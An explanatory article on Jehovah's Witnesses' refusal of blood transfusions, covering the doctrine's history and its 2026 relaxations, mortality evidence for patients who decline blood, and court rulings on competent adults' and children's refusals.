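# Jehovah's Witness Transfusion Refusals and the Exception for Children

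## What do Jehovah's Witnesses refuse, and what changed in 2026?

Jehovah's Witnesses are a Christian denomination that began in the United States in the nineteenth century and now has about nine million members in more than 200 countries and territories. Since 1945 they have taught that the Bible forbids blood transfusion, and some have died after refusing one. The Governing Body, a small group in New York State, sets doctrine for Witnesses worldwide. In 2026 it changed this teaching twice, and donated whole blood is now the only transfusion it bans.

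The law treats the same refusal very differently depending on whether the patient is a competent adult or a child. Bernice Brooks, an adult Witness in Illinois, had made it clear that she would not accept blood. A court appointed a conservator to consent for her, and her doctors transfused her. In 1965 the Illinois Supreme Court reversed the authorization, and its ruling became a leading statement of a competent adult's right to refuse, according to *The End of an Absolute* (2026), by the ethicists Rafael Escandon and Ian Wolfe in Bioethics Today. If the patient had been a small child whose parents refused, a court would very probably have ordered the blood and a higher court would have let the order stand. Such orders are routine. Witness beliefs are arguably among the most common reasons doctors seek emergency treatment orders for children, according to *Jehovah's Witnesses leaders relax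 stance on autologous blood transfusions*, in the Australian medical publication AusDoc. The doctors give the same advice in both cases and are equally better placed to judge who will survive, so their expertise must carry some weight without being enough to decide the matter.

An adult's right to refuse a transfusion rests on informed consent, the rule that treatment needs the agreement of a competent patient who knows what matters to the choice. Because the rule requires agreement, it must also allow refusal. A competent patient has capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular medical decision. Someone may have capacity for a simple decision but not a complicated one, and may have it even when nearly everyone else thinks their choice is wrong. A young child lacks capacity, so parents ordinarily decide. The state also has the power to protect people who cannot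 protect themselves, above all children. Lawyers call this power *parens patriae*, Latin for "parent of the country", and judges rely on it when they order a transfusion over the parents' objection.

Philosophers also distinguish expertise, which is judging a subject more reliably than someone else does, from authority, which is the moral power to give another person a duty by telling them what to do. A hematologist may be far better than her patient at predicting whether he will survive an operation without transfused red cells, but that doesn't settle whether he does anything wrong by ignoring her. Drivers ought to stop when a police officer at a junction raises her hand, even if they know the roads better than she does.

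### The argument from scripture

The Witnesses' case starts from Genesis 9:4, where God lets Noah and his descendants eat animals but not their blood. Leviticus 17, part of the law given to ancient Israel, bans eating blood because a creature's life is in its blood, which God reserves for the altar. Anyone who eats blood is to be cut off from the people, and a hunter must pour the blood of his kill on the ground and cover it with dust. In Acts 15, the apostles meet in Jerusalem to decide which rules non-Jewish converts must keep. Their short list includes abstaining from blood, idolatry and sexual immorality.

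Witnesses do not think Christians live under the law of Moses, so Leviticus alone would not bind them. But the command to Noah came before that law and the apostles' decree came after it, and Witnesses take the two together to show that the rule about blood is permanent.

All three passages concern food, so applying them to transfusion takes a further argument. The Witnesses' leaders made that argument in *Questions From Readers* (1961), published in their magazine, The Watchtower. They granted that the apostles may not have had transfusion in mind, but held that the decree still covers it because a transfusion feeds the blood vessels directly with another person's blood.

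Critics attack this step most. Other Christian denominations read the biblical passages as references to Jewish dietary law. The neurologist Osamu Muramoto, a longstanding critic of the doctrine, objects that the gut digests blood that a person eats, whereas transfused blood keeps working as blood. He argues that a transfusion is more like an organ transplant, which Witnesses may accept, than a meal. Defenders of the doctrine answer that the issue is obedience and respect for life, not physiology. If so, medical arguments can't refute the rule, but this reply leaves open whether the apostles' rule was about medicine at all.

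### How the teaching grew

Witness publications once spoke well of transfusion. In 1940 their magazine *Consolation* presented a doctor's emergency donation of a quart of his own blood as heroic, according to *the modern historical perspective*, a timeline by AJWRB, a group that campaigns against the blood policy. Criticism began in the 1940s, when the techniques for storing blood and dividing it into parts were still new. IRR, a ministry critical of the Witnesses, notes that later Witness publications commonly date the ban to 1945. In July of that year the leaders condemned transfusion in *The Watchtower* as "pagan and God-dishonoring".

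At first the ban carried no set penalty. In May 1950 The Watchtower still told readers that anyone who disagreed could act on their own "responsibility before God". In January 1961 the leaders made unrepentant acceptance of a transfusion a ground for expulsion, after which other Witnesses shun the former member. A first offender who repented could stay, under surveillance and with further instruction. A member who defended the decision, accepted blood again or kept donating it was expelled. The same Watchtower article warned against treating the matter as optional and leaving it to individual conscience, but in 2026 the leaders did something close to that for most of the ban.

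The ban was at its widest in September 1961, when The Watchtower's *Respect for the Sanctity of Blood* applied it to whole blood and blood fractions, to the patient's own blood and other people's, and to transfusions and injections. Within two months the leaders began making exceptions, first for certain fractions used in treatments such as vaccination. By 2000 they had organized the exceptions into a system.

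The rules depend on how blood banks divide blood. They usually separate a donation into its main components: red cells, which carry oxygen; white cells, which fight infection; platelets, which help blood clot; and plasma, the fluid that holds the rest. Manufacturers can process these further into fractions. Plasma, for example, yields albumin, clotting factors for people with hemophilia, and the antibodies in gamma globulin injections. The leaders wrote in The Watchtower's *Questions From Readers* (June 2000) that accepting whole blood or any main component violates God's law. They left fractions to each member's conscience because the Bible gives no details about them. They added that antibodies pass naturally from a pregnant woman's blood to her fetus, so some Christians might conclude that moving a fraction from one person to another is acceptable.

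Muramoto found the boundary arbitrary. Witnesses could not accept platelets, which make up about 0.17 percent of blood by volume, but could accept albumin, which makes up about 2.2 percent. The placenta offers a biological reason for treating some fractions differently, but the leaders cited no verse that separates components from fractions.

Four months later, *Questions From Readers* (2000), in the October 15 issue of The Watchtower, addressed the use of a patient's own blood. It ruled out banking blood before an operation for later use, on the grounds that Leviticus and Deuteronomy require blood that has left the body to be poured out. It left several procedures during treatment to each Witness's personal decision. In hemodilution, the surgical team diverts some of the patient's blood into an external circuit, dilutes what remains in the body, and later returns the diverted blood. In cell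 salvage, the team collects blood from the wound, filters it and returns the red cells. The use of heart-lung machines and dialysis was also a personal decision. The leaders suggested that members ask themselves whether blood outside the body was still part of them, even if its flow was interrupted for a time.

### The two announcements of 2026

On March 20, 2026, the Governing Body dropped its rule against Witnesses storing their own blood. Gerrit Lösch, one of its members, said in a video that each Christian must decide how his own blood will be used in medical and surgical care, including whether to have it removed, stored and given back. The stated reason was that the Bible does not comment on the subject. In October 2000, the leaders had written that the practice "directly contradicts" Leviticus and Deuteronomy. The Governing Body called the change a "clarification", and AP's *Jehovah’s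 Witnesses ease policy on transfusions* reported that Lösch did not detail what had prompted it.

The change helped in few medical situations. Hospitals collect a patient's own blood between about six weeks and five days before a planned operation, so the change does not help after a car crash or a sudden hemorrhage. Collection can leave the patient anemic, and many Witnesses live in countries where few hospitals offer storage. Mitch Melin, a former member whom AP interviewed, pointed out that the change also did not help a child who needs repeated transfusions during cancer treatment. AABB's *Jehovah’s Witnesses to Permit Autologous Blood Transfusion* (2026), a notice from the blood-banking association, reported that the ban on other people's blood remained.

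In March, many former members asked why the Bible's silence did not also permit accepting donated blood. On September 18, the Governing Body extended the same reasoning to red cells, white cells, platelets and plasma from another person, announcing that accepting them is a matter of personal conscience. WPLG's *Jehovah’s Witnesses allow blood-derived products but keep ban on whole-blood transfusions* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Jackson, another Governing Body member, as saying that this holds "in all medical and surgical care". Witnesses may also now give blood if the clearly expressed purpose is to supply components or fractions. The refusal of whole-blood transfusions, which the official release describes as a core teaching based on Acts 15:20, has not changed. In the denomination's text, *Each Witness Now Decides Whether to Accept or Donate Main Blood Components* (2026), the spokesman Paul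 Gillies also says that congregations do not involve themselves in decisions left to individual conscience.

| | 2000 to March 19, 2026 | March 20 to September 17, 2026 | From September 18, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole blood from a donor | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| Main blood components from a donor | Ban | Ban | Personal decision |
| Fractions | Personal decision | Personal decision | Personal decision |
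| Own blood, stored before surgery | Ban | Personal decision | Personal decision |
| Own blood, returned during treatment | Personal decision | Personal decision | Personal decision |
| Giving blood for use as main components | Ban | Ban | Personal decision |

The new rule is harder to explain than the old one. In June 2000 the leaders called God's law on blood "not open to reform to fit shifting opinions" and said it covered the main components. They now say it covers whole blood but not those components. The difference can be very small in practice, because hospitals often treat heavy bleeding by giving red cells, plasma and platelets together in roughly balanced amounts, which comes close to recreating whole blood. The release sets no limit on such combinations.

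### What is left of the ban

The remaining restriction rules out very little for most patients. Blood banks separate donations into components so that one unit can treat several people, providing platelets for a leukemia patient whose blood is not clotting, for example, and red cells for a woman who has bled in childbirth. The Witnesses' leaders noted in *The Watchtower* in 2000 that most transfusions were of a component rather than whole blood. Hemant Mehta, an atheist blogger and harsh critic of the denomination, concludes in *Jehovah's Witnesses just gutted their deadly blood transfusion policy* (2026) that nearly every kind of transfusion patients typically receive is now open to Witnesses.

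The exception is emergency care for severe bleeding. Military medics have long used whole blood, and some civilian ambulance crews and trauma centers now use it too, because one bag supplies red cells, plasma and platelets. *AHRQ Releases Systematic Review* (2026) describes a US government review of what ambulance crews give to patients in hemorrhagic shock, in which blood loss leaves the organs short of oxygen. The reviewers looked at whole blood, other blood products and crystalloids, which are salt solutions containing no blood. They most often found no difference in the primary outcomes between these treatments and the alternatives. This does not prove that there is no difference, but it gives little reason to think that a Witness who accepts components loses much by refusing whole blood, as long as components are available. The case is harder when an ambulance carries only whole blood.

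A Witness who is now permitted to accept a component may still refuse it. Some will go on refusing all four, and others will take platelets but not red cells. A guide for clinicians, updated the day after the September announcement, therefore advises doctors to ask about each product separately and to stop relying on chart labels such as "JW—no blood" (AJWRB, 2026). It also warns that older directives may record choices made under the former rule. On September 19, some of the Witnesses' official web pages for clinicians still listed the main components as unacceptable.

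The court cases that shaped the law on Witness refusals arose under the old rule, when a member who knowingly accepted red cells and did not repent faced expulsion and shunning. The Governing Body now leaves the decision about red cells to each Witness. Escandon and Wolfe describe the change as a move from a centrally imposed ban toward individual autonomy. The change did not alter any country's law. A competent adult may still refuse, and parents who refuse for a young child may still end up in court.

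## How much more dangerous is it to refuse blood?

Most Witnesses who have surgery or give birth never need a transfusion, so refusing one does them no harm. Refusal is dangerous for the minority who bleed heavily or whose bodies stop making blood cells. Doctors gauge the danger mainly by hemoglobin, the protein in red cells that carries oxygen, measured in grams per deciliter of blood (g/dL). The World Health Organization defines anemia as a level below 13 g/dL in men and below 12 in women. As the level falls, the heart pumps harder to deliver the same amount of oxygen, and eventually it can't deliver enough.

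No ethics committee would let researchers withhold blood at random from people who are bleeding to death, so much of what doctors know about severe untreated anemia comes from patients who refused transfusion, most of them Witnesses. Almost all of this evidence predates the rule change of September 2026.

### Surgical patients

*Mortality and morbidity in patients with very low postoperative Hb levels* (Carson, 2002) reviewed the records of adults who declined red cells for religious reasons and had operations between 1981 and 1994. Of 2,083 eligible patients, 300 had a hemoglobin of 8 g/dL or less after surgery. Among patients with levels between 7.1 and 8.0, nobody died in hospital within 30 days, although 9.4 percent had a heart attack, an abnormal heart rhythm, heart failure or an infection. Among those with levels between 4.1 and 5.0, 34.4 percent died.

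For a patient with a hemoglobin level of 7.5 g/dL, the observed risk of death is zero, but a group of roughly 100 people could escape without a death by luck. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true risks reasonably compatible with the data, runs up to 3.7 percent. For a patient at 4.5 g/dL, the interval is 18.6 to 53.2 percent, which is wide because the estimate rests on only about 32 people. Even if the true risks lie at the closest ends of the two intervals, about 15 more patients per 100 would die at 4.5 g/dL than at 7.5.

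Carson also estimated that each lost gram multiplied the odds of death by 2.5, after adjusting for age, heart disease and severity of illness. The odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. A fall of three grams multiplies them by 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5, or nearly 16. That raises a 1 percent risk of death to about 14 percent, and a 3.7 percent risk to about 38 percent.

Patients in a later study did somewhat better. *An Update on Mortality and Morbidity in Patients* (Shander 2014) followed 293 adults, all but five of them Witnesses, who had surgery without transfusion between 2003 and 2012 and whose hemoglobin fell to 8 g/dL or below. Of these patients, 8.2 percent died. Each 1 g/dL drop in hemoglobin multiplied the adjusted odds of death by 1.82, so a 3 g/dL drop multiplied them by about 6. Fewer patients reached extremely low hemoglobin levels than in the earlier research,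 which Shander thought might reflect better care.

These numbers give the risk of dying without blood, but some of the patients who died would have died even with a transfusion. A patient at 4.5 g/dL has often had a harder operation or a worse hemorrhage than a patient at 7.5, and statistical adjustment removes only part of that difference. The numbers also describe groups, and individual patients vary. Weiskopf and colleagues diluted the blood of healthy volunteers to 5 g/dL in 1998 and saw no sign that their tissues were short of oxygen, and doctors have reported a survivor at 1.4. *Risk of anemia and transfusion triggers* (2005) reports that the risk rises faster as hemoglobin falls in people with heart disease. A doctor who predicts that a particular patient will die without blood may well be wrong, but the doctor's estimate of the chances is still much better than a layperson's.

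### Childbirth

Hemorrhage after birth can kill a healthy young woman within hours. *Are women who are Jehovah's Witnesses at risk of maternal death?* (Singla, Lapinski and colleagues, 2001) examined 11 years of births at Mount Sinai Medical Center in New York and found two deaths in 391 deliveries to Witnesses. *Maternal Mortality and Severe Maternal Morbidity Among Jehovah's Witnesses and Others Declining Blood Products* (Green, Abelman and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 160,516 pregnancies at seven New York hospitals. National records from the Netherlands cover a much longer period.

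| | Witness deliveries | Witness deaths | Witness deaths per 100,000 births | Comparison rate | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and colleagues | 391 | 2 | 512 | 12 | 44 (9–211) |
| Netherlands, 1983–2006 | about 8,850 | 6 | 68 | 11.7 | 6 |
| Green and colleagues, 2019–2024 | 373 | 1 | 268 | 4.4 | 61 (7.5–498) |

The ratio of 61 is based on a single death. If that woman had lived, the estimate would have been zero, so it adds little precision to the older estimates. The Dutch figures are more reliable, although the number of Witness deliveries was estimated from membership and birth rates. All six Dutch women died of hemorrhage, and refusal of red cells was an important factor in each death. Hemorrhage killed about one in 200,000 other Dutch mothers, so a Witness's risk of dying from it was about 130 times as high.

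The women in those six cases received neither blood nor a hysterectomy, which can stop the bleeding when drugs fail. Reviewers faulted the lack of a hysterectomy in two of the cases. Five other Dutch Witnesses survived with hemoglobin of 3.7 g/dL or less, two of them after a hysterectomy. Singla and colleagues also urged doctors to move quickly to a hysterectomy when a Witness bleeds.

The ratios are large partly because so few women in rich countries die in childbirth. At Mount Sinai, the mother survived about 199 of every 200 Witness deliveries, so before labor a doctor can warn a Witness only of a small absolute risk. The risk is much higher once she is bleeding. About 6 percent of the Mount Sinai deliveries, or some 23, involved a hemorrhage, and the two deaths amount to roughly one in twelve of those.

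### Why heart surgery seemed to tell a different story

*Outcome of patients who refuse transfusion after cardiac surgery* (Pattakos and colleagues, 2012) compared 322 Witnesses who had heart surgery at the Cleveland Clinic between 1983 and 2011 with similar patients who received blood. Fewer Witnesses had a heart attack after surgery (0.31 percent, compared with 2.8 percent), and more were alive after a year (95 percent, compared with 89 percent). By 20 years survival was about equal, at 34 percent for the Witnesses and 32 percent for the others. The researchers concluded that Witnesses did not appear to have a higher risk of surgical complications or long-term death.

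The researchers matched the Witnesses only with patients who had received transfusions, leaving out the 38,467 of the clinic's 87,453 other patients who got through surgery without one. This removed the easier cases from the comparison group but not from the Witness group. Matching patients on age or heart function before the operation can't correct for a selection that depends on what happened during it. *Blood Transfusion and Increased Perioperative Risk in Coronary Artery Bypass Grafts* describes the resulting bias, in which patients who receive blood tend to be sicker and are also harmed by the bleeding that led to the transfusion.

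Surgeons had also chosen which Witnesses to accept. MDedge's *Transfusions, Blood Conservation Yield Similar Outcomes After Cardiac Surgery* quotes Pattakos and colleagues acknowledging that these patients "likely represent a select group" whose doctors expected them to do well. Pattakos told HealthLeaders that people should not overinterpret the results.

Bloodless surgery is a set of methods for reducing the need for transfusion. *What to Do When You Can't Transfuse* lists those used at Johns Hopkins Hospital. Before an operation, doctors treat anemia and stop blood-thinning drugs in good time. During it, surgeons cut as little as they can, keep the patient warm and recover lost blood with cell salvage. Routine tests add to blood loss, and *Current perspectives and updates on transfusion strategies in critically ill anemic patients* reports that they take a median of about 40 milliliters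 a day from patients in intensive care. A patient who arrives with a hemoglobin of 10 g/dL and loses 3 ends at 7, where doctors start to consider transfusion. If iron and erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates red cell production, first raise the level to 12, the same loss leaves 9.

With this kind of care, planned heart surgery without blood has become quite safe for many patients. *Outcomes in cardiac surgery in 500 consecutive Jehovah's Witness patients* (Vaislic, Dalibon and colleagues, 2012) reported that deaths within 30 days fell from 3 percent in the first 250 patients to 1 percent in the next 250, even though the second group was on average 17 years older.

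A newer comparison avoids the main flaw of the Cleveland one. Nakano, Mota Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Coronary artery bypass grafting in Jehovah's Witness patients*, matched 26 Witnesses at a public hospital in São Paulo with 78 other patients, whether or not those patients received blood. No Witness died within 30 days, and three of the others did. But all the Witnesses had cell salvage, compared with 55 percent of the others, and most patients in both groups were at low risk. Twenty-six patients are also too few to rule out a true death rate above 10 percent. None of the Witnesses needed red cells, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when someone needs blood and goes without.

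Preparation takes weeks, but someone with a sudden hemorrhage or injuries from a car crash may have only minutes. Preparation also does not always work. Singla and colleagues gave erythropoietin to pregnant Witnesses and saw no significant rise in the proportion of their blood made up of red cells.

### How doctors found they were giving too much blood

For decades, many doctors gave red cells to almost anyone whose hemoglobin fell below 10 g/dL. A Canadian-led trial published in 1999 tested that practice by randomly assigning 838 critically ill adults to receive blood when their hemoglobin fell below 10 g/dL or only when it fell below 7. Patients assigned to the higher threshold had significantly more heart and lung complications, as Rawn reports in *Silent risks of blood transfusion*.

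Carson later helped test the same question in 2,016 patients with hip fractures, whose average age was 81 and who had or were at risk of heart disease. One group received blood only if their hemoglobin fell below 8 g/dL or they had symptoms such as chest pain. That group used 600 units of blood, and the other used 1,800. Carson told Today's Hospitalist in *Dialing back transfusion triggers* that doctors could safely wait to transfuse. A recommendation from the American Society of Anesthesiologists, published by the family doctors' association AAFP, states that hospital deaths are lower among patients assigned to a lower threshold.

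A Witness who declined blood at 9 g/dL in 1985 may have made a better medical choice than the doctor who urged it, so doctors should be modest about moderate anemia. That history doesn't support refusing blood at 4.5 g/dL, because even the trial patients who were given blood sparingly received it when their levels fell far enough. According to *Safety of ultra-permissive anemia within a cardiac surgery patient blood management program*, the trials found no benefit in transfusing heart surgery patients above 7.5 to 8 g/dL, but they were not designed to test more severe anemia. Doctors therefore have a greater advantage in judgment over their patients when death is close than in the range where doctors used to transfuse by habit.

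### Children

Carson and Shander studied only adults. Courts routinely order transfusions for young children, so hospitals have few chances to observe what happens to children who don't receive them. The case for treating a child therefore relies more on physiology and on results in adults.

A child has less blood than an adult. A one-year-old who weighs 10 kilograms has about 800 milliliters, and would lose half of it by losing 400, slightly less than an adult gives at a blood drive. Preparation before planned surgery helps children as it does adults, but an injured child may need transfused red cells before any drug could raise the child's own red cell count.

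Leukemia poses a different problem because this cancer crowds out normal blood cell production in the marrow. Chemotherapy then suppresses production further, often for weeks at a time. Careful surgery and cell salvage don't help, since the patient is mainly failing to make blood rather than losing it. Erythropoietin does not replace the missing platelets, and a child without enough platelets can bleed into the brain. Doctors can give weaker chemotherapy, but that may leave some of the cancer alive.

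*A dream or reality* describes a protocol at London Health Sciences Centre in Canada for giving adults stem cell transplants, a treatment for some blood cancers, without transfusion. Ideally, patients start with hemoglobin above 11 g/dL and a normal platelet count, and before consenting they are warned of a 10 percent risk of death from bleeding, anemia or infection. Many children with newly diagnosed leukemia are already anemic and short of platelets. In rich countries, about nine in ten children with the most common form of leukemia now survive at least five years, on treatment that relies on transfusion. We can't tell from the adult figures how much a particular child's chance of survival would fall without blood, but it could fall a long way.

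### Do 1,000 Witnesses die each year?

People often cite an estimate that about 1,000 Witnesses die each year because they refuse blood. Among some nine million Witnesses, that would mean one death a year for every 9,000 members. The source they usually give is a 2016 review in *Obstetrical & Gynecological Survey*, which repeated the estimate and did not count deaths.

Childbirth allows a rough check. If Witnesses everywhere had children at the Dutch rate of about 12 births per 1,000 people, they would have about 108,000 births a year. About 70 of the mothers would die at the Dutch death rate, and about 550 at the Mount Sinai rate. Nearly all of these deaths would be beyond the number expected among other women. Surgery, accidents, internal bleeding and cancer would add to either number. A total of 1,000 is therefore believable, but the true figure could be well below or above it.

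In 2012, the intensive care physician Anne-Marie Welsh reported a much larger estimate, of as many as 100,000 deaths since 1945. That would average about 1,500 a year over a period when the denomination was mostly far smaller than it is now. This is hard to reconcile with 1,000 a year today unless refusal used to be several times as deadly, so the estimate deserves less weight. Both estimates were made before members were allowed to accept red cells and platelets, which should reduce deaths if many members do so.

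### What the odds leave open

Suppose a surgeon tells two Witnesses, each with a hemoglobin of 4.5 g/dL, that about a third of such patients die without blood. The first replies that modern bloodless medicine has made transfusion unnecessary. That is a medical claim, and the evidence from surgical patients is against it. The second believes the surgeon's figure but still refuses, because she is convinced that God forbids her to take another person's red cells, regardless of what the Governing Body now permits. She understands her chances, so the surgeon has no medical mistake to correct. The surgeon knows far more than she does about whether she will live, but not about what God requires of her or how much risk to her life she should accept to obey.

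## Why do courts let a competent adult refuse life-saving blood?

In the early 1960s, a Witness who refused blood could not be sure an American judge would support her. Judges had few precedents, and hospitals often went to court when the patient had only hours or minutes to live. In 1962 a New York judge let 69-year-old Jacob Dilgard refuse a transfusion, and Dilgard died, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Blood Transfusions and Medical Care against Religious Beliefs*. A year later, a federal judge in Washington authorized blood for a 25-year-old mother against her will.

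### The judge at the bedside

Jessie Jones arrived at Georgetown University Hospital in September 1963 with a ruptured ulcer, having lost two-thirds of her blood. She and her husband were Witnesses and refused a transfusion. A trial judge turned down the hospital's request for permission to give one, so at four in the afternoon its lawyers went to J. Skelly Wright, a judge on the federal appeals court. Wright went to the hospital, where the doctors told him that Mrs. Jones would die without blood and had a better than even chance with it. When he explained this to her, the only words he could make out were "Against my will." He asked whether she would oppose a transfusion if the court allowed it, and understood her to say that it would then not be her responsibility. He signed the order at 5:20.

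Wright (1964), in *Application of the President and Directors of Georgetown College, Inc*, gave several reasons for ordering a transfusion. Mrs. Jones was too ill to decide, so a court could act as her guardian, as it would for a child. She had a seven-month-old baby, and a state that forbids parents to abandon their children should not allow "this most ultimate of voluntary abandonments". The doctors and the hospital risked civil and criminal liability if they let her die. She had also come to the hospital because she wanted to live. Wright thought her religion forbade her only to consent, so she could keep both her life and a clear conscience if a court made the decision.

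Mrs. Jones rejected that last, ingenious argument. Within a month she asked the full appeals court to cancel the order, arguing that forcing blood on her had violated her conscience. The judges declined to rehear the case, but several objected to what Wright had done, as the opinions in the D.C. Circuit's *Application of the President and Directors of Georgetown College, Inc* (1964) show. Three wanted to strike his order from the record, because the hospital had never filed a proper case and a single appeals judge had no power to decide one. One of them, Warren Burger, later Chief Justice of the United States, doubted that the hospital had any right for a court to enforce, since the couple had offered to sign a waiver of liability. He wrote that Americans' right to be let alone covers foolish and even absurd ideas, "such as refusing medical treatment even at great risk".

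Other judges still followed Wright. In *United States v. George*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut took an emergency call on the evening of March 17, 1965, and authorized blood for a man named Elishas George, finding the case much like that of Mrs. Jones. The day after the call, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled for Bernice Brooks.

Brooks, who had a peptic ulcer, had repeatedly told her doctor over two years that she would not accept blood. She and her husband had signed a release, and the doctor's side had promised to stop trying to persuade her. The doctor then went to court with government lawyers, and nobody told the family. Underwood (1965), in *In re Estate of Brooks*, was willing to assume that by then she was too weak to decide, but held that her earlier refusal still governed. This answered Wright's comparison with a child, because a small child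 has made no earlier competent decision for a court to follow.

Underwood based the ruling on the constitutional protection of religion. The government could limit religious conduct that clearly and presently endangered public health, welfare or morals, but Brooks endangered nobody else. Judges therefore had to respect her beliefs even if they considered them "unwise, foolish or ridiculous". Underwood said the Georgetown case was different because Mrs. Jones had a young child, while both of Brooks's children were adults, so his ruling left open whether the mother of a small child could refuse.

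### Battery and the interests of the state

Later courts mostly relied on the law of battery, which is older and broader and does not depend on religion. Battery means intentionally touching someone in a harmful or offensive way without consent. A surgeon who operates on a competent patient without her agreement commits battery even if the operation cures her. In 1914 the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that every adult of sound mind has a right to determine what is done with his own body. An atheist who refuses blood because he fears infection has the same protection as a Witness, and neither has to persuade a judge that his reason is good.

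A Canadian case shows how far the rule goes. In June 1979, a car carrying Georgette Malette, 57, hit a truck head-on near Kirkland Lake, Ontario. Her husband died, and she reached the hospital unconscious and bleeding heavily. A nurse found a signed card in her purse that asked doctors, in French, not to give her blood under any circumstances. David Shulman, the family physician on duty in the emergency department, knew about the card but transfused her when her blood pressure collapsed. Her daughter arrived about three hours later and demanded that he stop, but he refused.

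Malette recovered and sued. The trial judge found that Shulman had acted promptly, competently and with good motives, and that he might well have saved her life. The judge also found that Shulman had committed battery, and awarded Malette 20,000 Canadian dollars. The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the award in *Malette v. Shulman* (1990). The appeal judges accepted Shulman's medical judgment but held that it was no defense to battery.

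A government or hospital that wants to override a refusal has to show that some public interest outweighs the patient's right to control her own body. American courts usually consider four such interests: preserving life, preventing suicide, protecting third parties, and protecting the ethical integrity of the medical profession. The highest court in Massachusetts set out these four in the *Saikewicz* case in 1977.

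Preserving life seems the strongest of the four interests. In Ontario, Shulman's lawyer argued that it should prevail when a doctor has had no chance to warn the patient. The judges agreed that the state may compel treatment to stop a contagious disease from spreading, but held that its interest in preserving a competent patient's life must generally give way to her interest in directing that life. They reasoned that free choice is part of what makes life valuable. The trial judge had added that people honor soldiers and police officers who put something else above their own survival, and he considered religious martyrdom a similar motive.

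A patient who survives because doctors forced blood on her has lost the choice that mattered most to her, and she may live for decades believing she was made to take part in a grave sin. One can object that respect for her freedom should favor keeping her alive, because a dead patient makes no further choices. But that is a better reason to make sure she means her refusal than to ignore it once she plainly does.

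Judges have disagreed about what follows when a Witness refuses blood but does not want to die. Wright took Mrs. Jones's wish to live as a reason to treat her, while the Ontario judges concluded that the interest in preventing suicide did not apply to Malette because she had not wished to die. The Ontario view is more convincing. A Witness who accepts surgery, drugs and salt solutions but refuses blood is trying to survive, and wanting to live does not commit her to accepting every possible means of staying alive.

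The interest in medical ethics had more force in 1963, when a hospital could not be sure whether it would be sued for transfusing a patient or charged with manslaughter for letting her die. The Ontario judges removed most of that dilemma by holding that a doctor who honors a valid refusal breaches no duty to the patient or her family. They acknowledged the distress of a doctor who has to watch an avoidable death, but reasoned that the requirement of consent would mean nothing if a doctor's conscience could override the patient's choice.

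Courts in the United States, Canada and Britain now almost always uphold a competent adult's refusal when it affects only herself. In *Cruzan* (1990), a case about a woman in a persistent vegetative state, the US Supreme Court assumed that competent people have a constitutional right to refuse even treatment that keeps them alive. Judges remain divided only over the state's interest in protecting third parties.

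### Doubts about a card

Shulman had also argued that he could not tell whether the card expressed what Malette wanted. She might have left the faith since signing it, signed under pressure from relatives, or not understood the risks. She might also have changed her mind if a doctor had been able to tell her that she was about to die.

All of these things were possible, but Shulman had no evidence for any of them. A doctor could raise the same questions about any card, so if they were enough to override one, no card could bind anyone. The appeal judges held that a doctor must follow written instructions unless he has reason to believe that they do not represent the patient's wishes. Shulman's belief that the refusal was a terrible mistake was not such a reason, but he would have had one if Malette's daughter had told him that her mother had left the denomination a year earlier.

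Shulman's lawyer wanted the court to require an "informed refusal", made after a doctor had explained the dangers of the patient's actual condition. The judges answered that Malette had written the card for situations in which that conversation would be impossible. She had also refused blood on religious grounds, which a doctor's advice about her injuries would not address.

The teaching changes of 2026 may make some old cards harder to interpret. The Ontario judges relied partly on medical staff's common knowledge of what Witnesses believed about blood. That knowledge is now a poorer guide to a 2019 card that refuses red cells. The patient may have kept the card because she still refuses them, or she may have forgotten to replace it. The change in doctrine does not show that she changed her mind, but it gives a doctor today a more specific reason to ask her relatives than Shulman had.

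### Europe and Brazil

In *Case of Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights considered a patient who had done nearly everything possible to make her refusal known. In August 2017 Rosa Pindo Mulla, who lived in Soria in northern Spain, registered a directive refusing whole blood and all four of its main components, even to save her life, and named two friends to represent her. In June 2018 a fibroid in her uterus bled so heavily that her hemoglobin fell from 12.2 to 4.7 g/dL within two days. She again refused blood in writing. Her doctors sent her by ambulance to La Paz hospital in Madrid, about 240 kilometers away, which offered alternatives to transfusion.

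While Pindo Mulla was on the road, three anesthesiologists at La Paz faxed a duty judge for instructions. They did not give her name, and they wrote that she had verbally rejected "all types of treatment", when she had rejected only blood. An hour later the judge authorized any treatment necessary to save her. She arrived conscious, with the highest possible score on the scale doctors use to measure alertness, but nobody told her about the judge's order or asked for her consent. Surgeons removed her uterus and gave her three transfusions of red cells, and she found out the next day. Spanish courts rejected her appeals, in part because the copy of the refusal form that the hospital had given her lacked her signature, although she had signed the original.

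All 17 judges of the Grand Chamber, the European court's most senior panel, found that Spain had violated her right to respect for private life, read in light of her freedom of religion. They held that in ordinary care a competent adult may refuse treatment even if she will die. In an emergency the state also has a duty to protect life, so doctors and judges must check more before following a refusal. They must know of the refusal and make sure that it is clear, specific and current, and that the patient made it freely, with capacity and an understanding of the consequences. If they have reasonable grounds for doubt, they must make reasonable efforts to find out what the patient wants, and if the doubt remains they should treat her.

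The ruling protects patients less than the unanimous vote suggests. The judges criticized how the Spanish authorities reached the decision, because the duty judge had incomplete and partly false information and nobody assessed whether Pindo Mulla could still decide for herself. They did not rule on what the duty judge should have done with the full facts, as eight of them stressed in a separate opinion. Those eight also voted against compensating her for distress, noting that the transfusions had saved her life, but they lost by one vote. The court awarded her 12,000 euros, plus legal costs. Two other judges complained that their colleagues had been too paternalistic and should have said plainly that the choice was hers. Lesseliers (2024), in *Pindo Mulla v. Spain*, asks whether fair procedure is enough to protect a patient's autonomy.

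The right to refuse is also less settled when the decision was made in advance. Of 39 other European countries the court's researchers surveyed, 17 formally recognize advance directives in law, seven respect a clear earlier refusal without detailed rules, and 15 have no specific provision. Some countries that formally recognize directives also allow exceptions. Doctors in Portugal need not follow a directive if looking it up would delay urgent treatment, and doctors in Cyprus can override one to save a life. Because practice varies so much, the judges left each country to decide whether advance directives are legally binding.

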